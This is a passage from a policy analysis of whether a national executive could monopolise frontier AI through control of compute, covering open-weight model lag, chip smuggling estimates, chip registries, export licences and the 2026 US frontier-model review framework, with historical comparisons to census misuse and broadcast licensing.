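A rival does not need to train its own model if someone else publishes a good one. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 comparison.

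The gap in hacking ability is somewhat wider, and it would matter a great deal to a leader who wanted to break into other institutions' systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI later used its own cyber index to place Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

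CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with a lag of only a few months, because the best models can improve a lot in that time when progress is fast. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

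Developers cannot take back a model once they publish it. AISI treats this as a danger because criminals can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The same permanence would protect a newspaper or an opposition party facing a hostile government.

Open-weight models are only a partial check on a government monopoly. Both measures of their lag count from the public release of the closed model, so an executive that never released its best system could be more than four to seven months ahead. Open-weight models also exist only because companies with computing clusters choose to publish them. An American president might forbid American companies to do so, but could not command the Chinese companies that made the strongest open models in AISI's tests. Beijing could, and if both governments stopped publication, the supply of new open models might nearly end. Existing models would remain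 in use but gradually fall behind.

### Chips outside the government's reach

Export controls show how well a determined government can keep chips from a rival. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and investigative journalism to estimate that smugglers had still moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and more than xAI was using at the time. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what fraction of the smuggling has been detected.

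Domestic chips would be easier to control in one respect, because most of them sit in a few companies' very large data centres. Small holdings would be harder to find. At the speeds assumed earlier, about 1,000 H100s could perform the training run for Kimi K2.5 in twelve weeks. They would draw roughly 1.25 megawatts before cooling, a twentieth of the 20,000-chip cluster's demand. The research leading up to the run would take more chips, but a 1,000-chip cluster is far too small to identify from above. *The Closing Window* warns that falling compute requirements will let developers train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, and that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough.

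Training can also be spread over several sites. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies may do this as power runs short, since on current trends the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Inspectors would then have more sites to find, but each would still be a supercomputer with a large power supply. Frontier training on thousands of home machines would weaken a monopoly much more, but the trend towards multi-site training is not evidence that this would work.

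Foreign clusters are the largest gap in an American monopoly. Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary because they count different things. Pilz and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the computing performance in their sample was in China in 2025. Epoch's figure of just over 5 per cent covers what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips and rented foreign machines. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is about an eighth of the world's total and more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

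The US government could reduce the Chinese total by cutting off China's access to rented machines, which China would struggle to replace. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China's compute would prevent a world monopoly, but a foreign cluster helps a president's domestic opponents, such as Congress, only if its owners give them access or release the models trained on it.

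### What could make the lead last

Better algorithms do not reduce a lead in the number of AI copies an actor can run. If a new method lets a rival run twice as many copies on each chip, the leader can use it too, so a leader with ten times the chips can still run ten times as many copies.

This advantage seems to be growing more important. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for inference, but in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between the two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, even though capacity for agentic inference (running models through long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

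Scarce compute would limit how many AI attacks someone could run at once, as AISI's network attacks illustrate. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. On the earlier assumptions, one chip could process that many tokens in seven hours to three days, so almost anyone could afford an attempt. Making 100,000 attempts in the same afternoon would require a very large cluster, and a government that controlled the clusters could decide who was allowed to do that.

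AI-driven research might also widen the lead in capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that improve their own software at an accelerating pace, without additional chips. If the leader kept the results secret, the two sides would no longer have the same *g*. A leader with a starting advantage of *k* in chips and algorithms combined would be ahead by a factor of *k* × (*g*<sub>leader</sub> ÷ *g*<sub>rival</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. A tenfold advantage would grow to fortyfold in two years if *g* were 6 for the leader and 3 for the rival.

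Whether chips would confer this advantage is disputed. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This suggests that whoever has the most chips will tend to make the next such discovery, and that runaway progress from software alone is less likely because the need to run experiments would slow it. If the team is wrong and major advances take little compute, AI could speed up its own software development very quickly, but a well-staffed rival with few chips might start the same process. The worst case for everyone else is probably a discovery that requires a large cluster, brings gains quickly and stays secret.

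### Which monopoly is plausible

By controlling chips alone, an American executive could plausibly monopolise frontier training at home and lead the rest of the world by a wide margin. If a rival had a tenth of its compute, the executive could keep a given capability to itself for between seven months and two years. Recent evidence on algorithms and open-weight models points to the shorter end of that range. A secret breakthrough in AI-driven research could extend the period by an unknown amount.

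Seven months could be enough for a self-coup if the AI were powerful enough to make one possible, but it is short for the slower dismantling of checks that Bermeo describes. In Turkey, four years passed between the 2010 referendum and the 2014 law on judges. To stay ahead for that long, an executive would have to keep training new models faster than its rivals could copy the old ones.

Superiority in numbers could last much longer, since it depends on holding the chips and replacing them as they age. Control of compute supports this form of monopoly better than any other.

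A government could not plausibly monopolize all use of capable AI by controlling compute, because many copies of many models already exist and running one takes few chips. An executive who wanted to stop a newspaper from using AI would have to police the newspaper itself, not just the supply of chips.

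## Chip registries and reports on large clusters

A government has to find AI chips before it can license, commandeer or seize them. Nvidia knows whom it sold chips to, and each cloud company knows what it owns, but the United States has no official list covering all of them, which a chip registry would provide. Registration is the mildest of the four powers because it doesn't stop anyone from using a chip. The danger is that an executive could use the list to exercise the other three.

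### How a registry would work

A chip's record would begin at the factory, where the maker gives it a serial number. Sellers would report each transfer, so every chip always had one registered owner. The owner would report where the chip was installed and, if it was part of a large cluster, the cluster's total capacity. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, a list of owners would reveal little about who was training which model. A complete registry would also need cloud companies to name their largest customers.

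| Entry | Who would report it | What an executive could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Chip maker | How many chips exist |
| Transfers | Sellers and resellers | Who is expanding, and how fast |
| Owner | Buyer | Which organisations have AI capacity of their own |
| Site | Owner | Where to send inspectors or police |
| Cluster capacity | Owner | Who could train a frontier model |
| Large customers | Cloud company | Who depends on rented chips, and on which landlord |

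The registrar would compare these reports with one another and with the chips themselves. If a seller reported 1,000 chips and the buyer only 900, one of them would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of *n* will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A sample of 300 therefore gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 1 per cent are missing, whether the cluster holds 20,000 chips or 200,000. Sampling cannot find chips that nobody registered. An owner who could not account for missing chips might face a fine, a ban on further purchases or a smuggling investigation.

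Cloud companies already hold much of this information because they need it to bill their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty monitoring and enforcement methods by how close they are to use. Billing records can be used now, but they leave out chips that companies run on their own premises. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A tamper-resistant counter built into the chip to record its operations still needs years of research. Ansari points out that governments which set compute thresholds have relied on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

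### The American attempt

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closer to a domestic chip registry than anything the United States had tried before. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to report their plans, who owned the model's weights (its trained parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or held a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report its location and total computing power.

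These thresholds were high. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, a cluster needed 50,000 chips to be reportable. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculations would have been exempt, but its user would have had to report a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the cluster could complete in about ten weeks. Epoch AI's estimate puts even GPT-5 below the threshold for models.

The Commerce Department began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. In January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as frontier developers. That September, in a Federal Register notice (2024), it proposed making the reports regular. Every quarter, companies would email the bureau a list of any training runs or clusters they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. The bureau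 would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer, and could then demand clarifications within seven days. The questions would have to cover training, weights, security and test results, but the bureau could add others. It expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to the rule's reliance on computing thresholds. For legal authority, Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law better known for letting presidents direct industrial supply. Republican critics argued that Congress had never meant the law to support ongoing supervision of a civilian technology.

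The act lets the president demand reports and inspect premises when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer it, and this power expressly covers studies of whether industry can support national defence. Commerce reasoned that weapons makers were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. That reading of the act is plausible for a survey but more strained for a reporting duty with no end date, and the same reasoning would cover almost any important technology.

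The courts never settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce did not issue a final rule. Ansari thinks the episode nevertheless showed that the government can administer compute reporting. As long as the Defense Production Act's information powers remain in force, another president could order a similar survey without asking Congress, and could set lower thresholds.

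### Tracking chips abroad

The US has since shifted its efforts to chips abroad, to keep them from China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended export controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s, far below the 50,000 threshold that Biden's order set for domestic clusters.

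Suppliers cannot comply without knowing who the data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau expects them to keep records of the data centre's identity checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If a data centre refuses to supply this information, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything. These records are roughly like the last row of the table above, but spread across many companies' files. American companies are exempt from new licence requirements in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but only if someone reports on the shipments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes monthly reports from the companies that receive the chips, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim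 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter must report.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had backed a bill to extend them to remote access. It issued the rule while the bill was still pending. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to assert wider authority than the bureau had claimed before. The law firm also notes Commerce's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The bureau would be the natural home for a chip registry, and it evidently takes instructions from the White House on how to use its powers.

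Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make Commerce require some means of detecting when exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and it allowed Commerce to waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Commerce could choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

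Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could anticipate, and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound because the sampling formula assumes that the owner can't borrow chips to replace missing ones before an inspection.

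Location tracking usually works by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that comes back within one millisecond must have come from within 100 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner without extracting the key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not always from Singapore.

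The semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, although Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software.

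Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software sends readings from each server to the company's cloud service, and on newer chips it can prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers can then show the bureau's auditors what hardware they have and where it is. The system covers a little over 100,000 chips, a tiny part of the world's stock. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing.

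Other governments are starting to collect similar records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

### How an executive could use the list

Suppose a president had a registry that listed every American cluster above 750 chips and the cloud companies' large customers. Officials could search it for universities, state governments, media companies and the firms that supply AI to the opposition party. They would see which of these owned chips and which could lose access if a single cloud company dropped them. The president could then delay one organisation's licence, send inspectors to another and pressure a third's landlord, giving a technical reason for each decision.

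Reports of future plans would be especially useful to a president who wanted to preserve a lead in compute, because such a lead may protect a given capability only briefly. Under the 2024 proposal, a rival building a cluster of reportable size would have had to report it up to six months ahead, so the president could act before the cluster was running.

The bureau's questions about security create a different risk. A full set of answers would describe how each leading developer protects its model weights from theft. An executive that wanted to copy a model and retrain it to obey would then have a description, held in one office, of the defences it needed to get past.

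A chip registry would tell the government less about the largest sites, because news reports already cover clusters like Colossus and Google is known to own many chips. The added danger comes mostly from information about medium-sized clusters and customer lists, which outsiders cannot see. There is no documented case of a leader using a chip registry against opponents, but hardly any registries exist, so an older government list provides better evidence.

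### The census and Japanese Americans

A 1929 law required the US Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. *After Pearl Harbor* (2000), a paper by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, describes how the bureau used the 1940 census after Japan's attack in December 1941. Within days, the bureau was producing tables of the Japanese American population. It later gave the army counts for areas as small as a city block and sent a senior statistician to the West Coast to help plan the removal of more than 100,000 people, most of them American citizens.

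Those tables contained no names, so the bureau could claim it had obeyed the law. But its director told an advisory committee in January 1942 that he would help the military check on individuals if people seemed to be missing. In March, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give any of the department's records to any agency that requested them in writing for use in the war.

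In *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (2007), Seltzer and Anderson present evidence that the Treasury Secretary asked in August 1943 for information on people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and that the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people in about a week. They did not find that the bureau had handed over names on the West Coast, where its tables had been enough for the army's purpose. The wartime exception to census confidentiality lapsed in 1947.

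Chip owners are in a much stronger position than the families the army removed. Most are rich companies with lawyers, and a registry of machines need not record anyone's ancestry. The census also made the removal faster and more systematic, but the authorities had other ways to find people. The president did not have to defy Congress, which changed the law for him. The precedent is therefore weak evidence about a leader who acts alone, but strong evidence that a confidentiality clause may fail in the kind of emergency an ambitious leader would invoke.

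The 2024 chip proposal's promise of confidentiality was weaker than the census promise Congress suspended in 1942. Information collected under the Defense Production Act is confidential unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense", so the president could have lifted the protection without a new statute. By coincidence, the reports would have gone to the Commerce Department, which also oversaw the census.

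### Collecting less and watching the readers

The surest protection is not to collect the information. Order 14110 had this safeguard while it was in force, since its high thresholds would have kept nearly every university and newspaper off the list. But high thresholds also make a registry less useful for safety. One that starts at 50,000 chips would miss a cluster of 1,000, which is enough for a training run like Kimi K2.5's. Thresholds are also easy to lower when the executive sets them. Commerce could have lowered them under the order, which told it to update the technical conditions.

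Publishing only totals would protect owners less than it might seem. During the Second World War, the US Army used population totals without names to find Japanese American neighbourhoods. With at most 15 companies reporting, a table of computing capacity by state would identify most of the owners.

A more promising design is a report that gives only a yes or a no. To enforce export controls, officials need to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, not its exact location. For training rules, they may need to know only whether a run exceeded its permitted size. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) proposes similar limits on what chips record. Regulators could learn whether training had passed a threshold, but could not see the data. The proposal also allows snapshots of the weights, which seems too permissive, because a full snapshot is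 a copy of the model. A hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original, would reveal much less.

An outside auditor could already read a company's billing records and give the government a yes-or-no answer. A stronger version, in which the hardware produces a proof that doesn't depend on trust, is still a proposal. Ansari places on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods, and cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

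Someone must still hold any detailed records that remain. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be and why anyone should trust them, and imagine the FBI feeding data from chips into a national database. The 2024 proposal would have left the records with the executive. Fleet Intelligence leaves them with Nvidia, but Nvidia needs export licences and would find it hard to refuse the government that grants them. Eastland also reports that President Trump helped Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, return to his post after a brief resignation in November. An American registrar independent of the president is still only an idea, but the European Union offers a partial alternative. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the European Commission, so no national leader controls the records, although the notices cover models and not chips.

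Access logs are ordinary technology and would at least leave evidence of misuse. A chip registry's log would need to record the exact search and the official who made it, to avoid the vague entries in Flock's camera database, and someone outside the executive would have to read it. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the reported terms of the Chip Security Act provide for that.

Most of these designs limit what the executive can see. A duty to register the government's own clusters would instead show the legislature what computing power the executive has. The 2024 proposal covered citizens, residents, companies and other organisations but did not mention federal departments. The government's public AI inventory counts uses of AI rather than chips. Congress could therefore find it hard to tell whether a president was assembling the compute for a private AI workforce, particularly if agencies rented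 it.

A registration duty would have to cover the computing capacity the government rents as well as the chips it owns. Military secrecy is a reason not to publish the registry, but Congress already receives details of intelligence spending in a classified annex to the budget legislation, and it could receive cluster reports the same way. An executive might leave a cluster out of its reports, but if auditors could also read the sellers' reports, it would have to persuade the chip maker and the cloud company to leave the cluster out too in order to hide it.

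## Licences for chips, clusters and frontier models

A licence requirement makes an activity unlawful until an official permits it, so the Commerce Department can hold up an applicant simply by leaving the application unread. Under a registry, chip owners can keep using their chips even if nobody reads their registration forms.

A government can require a licence to export chips, to run a large cluster, or to train or release a frontier model. The United States requires licences for some chip exports and for some of the computing power that foreign data centres rent out, but no American statute requires a licence to own a cluster in the United States or to release a model. Several critics argue that the White House nevertheless created a licensing system for frontier models in the summer of 2026 without calling it one.

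Governments also license pilots, medicines and nuclear reactors, usually without endangering elections. Licensing becomes a danger to elections when an official can withhold a permit for reasons unrelated to its purpose.

### How a permit becomes leverage

Suppose a developer needs a permit to release its next model, and an official hints that it should stop selling to the opposition party. The developer sees a chance *p* that the official will hold up the permit if it refuses, which would cost it *L*. Yielding has its own cost *C*, such as the lost customer and a damaged reputation. A developer that cares only about money yields when:

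*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $20 million, the chance of reprisal is 30 per cent and yielding would cost $300 million. If the official can hold up the permit for a year, *L* is $7.3 billion and the expected loss from refusing is about $2.2 billion. The developer therefore gives in, even though it thinks the official is probably bluffing.

A court that can order the official to issue the permit would shorten the delay. If the developer is certain to win and the court rules after *T* days, *L* falls to $20 million × *T*. The expected loss then equals the cost of yielding at *T* = 300 ÷ (0.3 × 20) = 50 days, so the developer should refuse if it expects a ruling sooner than that.

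Few litigants are certain to win. If the developer wins with probability *q*, and must wait out the rest of the year if it loses, the expected delay is *T* + (1 − *q*)(365 − *T*) days.

| Court rules after | Expected loss from refusing, if certain to win | Expected loss from refusing, if 80% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $84 million | $505 million |
| 50 days | $300 million | $678 million |
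| 90 days | $540 million | $870 million |
| 210 days | $1,260 million | $1,446 million |

Refusing makes sense only if the expected loss is below $300 million. A developer with an 80 per cent chance of winning should expect to lose more than that even if the court rules on the first day. If the ruling takes 14 days, the developer would have to be about 90 per cent sure of winning for refusal to make sense. Fast courts therefore give limited help to a developer that can't tell whether it has met the licence's conditions.

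These numbers are invented, and real companies care about more than money. A company that expects one concession to bring further demands should put a higher value on *C*. A small company may not survive the delay. An official who expects to lose in court within a fortnight may never make the threat, which lowers *p*.

In the model, abuse of a licence can be hard to find because an official whose threat succeeds has no need to withhold the licence. The record shows only an ordinary application and approval.

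### Export licences at a price

Nvidia and its rival AMD faced a demand of this kind in 2025, but for money. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within earlier export limits. The next month Nvidia told investors that the restriction would cost it about $8 billion of revenue in one quarter. In August the two companies agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China, in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Fifteen per cent of $8 billion is $1.2 billion, so Nvidia stood to keep far more revenue by agreeing than by refusing.

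In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government's share of the sales rising to 25 per cent. The following month he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, including H200s passing through the United States on their way abroad, which gave the payment a firmer legal basis.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The government must therefore have collected little from those licences. The public learned the figures only because the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records in November.

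The 15 per cent deal had obvious legal problems. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law that authorises the export controls forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. But Nvidia and AMD were the companies best placed to sue, and both wanted the licences.

A payment also does not improve national security, which was the stated reason for controlling the chips. The administration argued that the H20 was too old to be dangerous. If so, taxpayers might reasonably share in the profits, but there would also have been little reason to withhold the licence. The deal shows an executive trading licences for something that Congress had not authorised it to demand, but it is not evidence of entrenchment, because the money was due to the Treasury and not to a campaign.

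Companies can also influence the government that licenses them. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. A president who depends on a few large licensees for money or political support may find it hard to refuse them.

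### Permission to rent out chips abroad

The remote-access rule of November 2026 moved American licensing from the sale of chips to their use. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. National Law Review explains that operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so an operator needs a licence if it starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, even if it bought them years earlier.

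Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Commerce issued an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, and the public could comment until January. Commerce's regulations call for the department to decide export licence applications or refer them to the president within 90 days, but several things pause this period, including checks on the buyer.

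Commerce can also require a licence simply by informing a company that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted data centre, which gives officials much more discretion than the numerical threshold does. This power is useful against smugglers, who adapt quickly to published rules, but an official could also use it to single out a company that had displeased the president. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the statute under which American courts normally review agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. In the model, this exemption lowers *q* and probably raises *T*.

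The rule gives a president little direct power over domestic opponents, because it concerns customers tied to China and about twenty other countries. It matters more as a precedent, because Commerce has made an operator's right to use its own chips depend partly on who rents them, without waiting for Congress. A domestic version could require a cloud company to get permission before serving a large customer, but it would need separate legal authority, since export law does not cover one American company renting an American chip to another.

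On Friday 20 November, four days after Commerce released the rule, Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. Associated Press (2026) reported that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials about the plan. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Democrats had just won both houses, so the threat may never be carried out. But a company planning a foreign data centre that would take years to pay for itself has to allow for some chance of the tax, and might ask the White House for an exemption. Building new clusters in the United States would also leave more of the world's compute within reach of American law.

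### The voluntary framework for frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

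The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government can still use other laws. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply quickly only by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order unprecedented.

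Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, but said the technique found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but outsiders could not test its account because the government had not published its reasons.

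Officials then asked OpenAI to delay a wide launch of GPT-5.6, so on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to Stratfor, OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. By 8 July the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

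In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. Others reached the same view independently. The journalist Timothy B. Lee did so in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently not even the administration.

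The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing", which is also correct. Apart from the two Anthropic models, developers could still lawfully release a model without approval, but they had to consider what the government might do next. This can be worse for a company than formal licensing, because the company has no application to file and no refusal to appeal. It also could not sue to enforce the order's disclaimer, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights.

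The White House finished the framework in early August and showed it to a handful of large companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open-weight models. Various officials conduct the review, rather than a single agency. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it.

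The White House did not publish the text, which was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it. How the reviews have worked in practice is therefore mostly unknown, and the best evidence is still the two episodes in June, before the framework existed.

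Secrecy also favours the companies that took part in the discussions. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on both the left and the right want the framework's text published.

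In Conner's worst case, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and give it the newest models before an election, while refusing the Democrats, and nobody outside would know. He presents this as hypothetical and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that it was worried about hacking and not merely punishing Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time. But nothing in the framework as reported would prevent the scenario Conner describes.

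### What happened to television licences

American television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and presidents have used this requirement as leverage. In a taped conversation on 15 September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told two aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" when it had to renew its television licence. The Post owned stations in Jacksonville and Miami. Around New Year 1973, rival groups, some of whose members had ties to Nixon, asked the FCC to give them the licences instead. The tape proves that Nixon wanted to use the renewals against the paper, but not that the White House organised the challenges.

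The Post's share price fell by almost half that January. Its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* that the defence cost more than a million dollars in legal fees. The Post went on reporting and kept both stations. It could defend its record in formal proceedings, and Nixon resigned before the dispute was over. Dropping the Watergate story would also have taken away much of what made the paper worth owning, so *C* was unusually high.

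In 2025 the FCC's power to approve mergers mattered as much as its power to renew licences. That July Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the editing of an interview. Later that month the FCC approved the transfer of CBS's station licences in Paramount's merger with Skydance, which promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, denied that the settlement had affected the decision. In September Carr threatened action over remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC. Nexstar, which owned many of ABC's affiliated stations and wanted FCC approval for its own merger, said it would drop the programme, and ABC suspended it the same day. After a public outcry, ABC brought Kimmel back within a week. The FCC had issued no order, so ABC had no formal decision to challenge in court.

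The pressure became formal in 2026. On 27 April Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over a joke about the president's wife. The next day the FCC ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply early for renewal, although none of their licences expired before 2028. It was the first such order to a major broadcaster in 50 years, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). Carr attributed the order to an investigation of diversity policies at Disney, ABC's owner. The stations filed under protest in May, and Disney and ABC sued in August.

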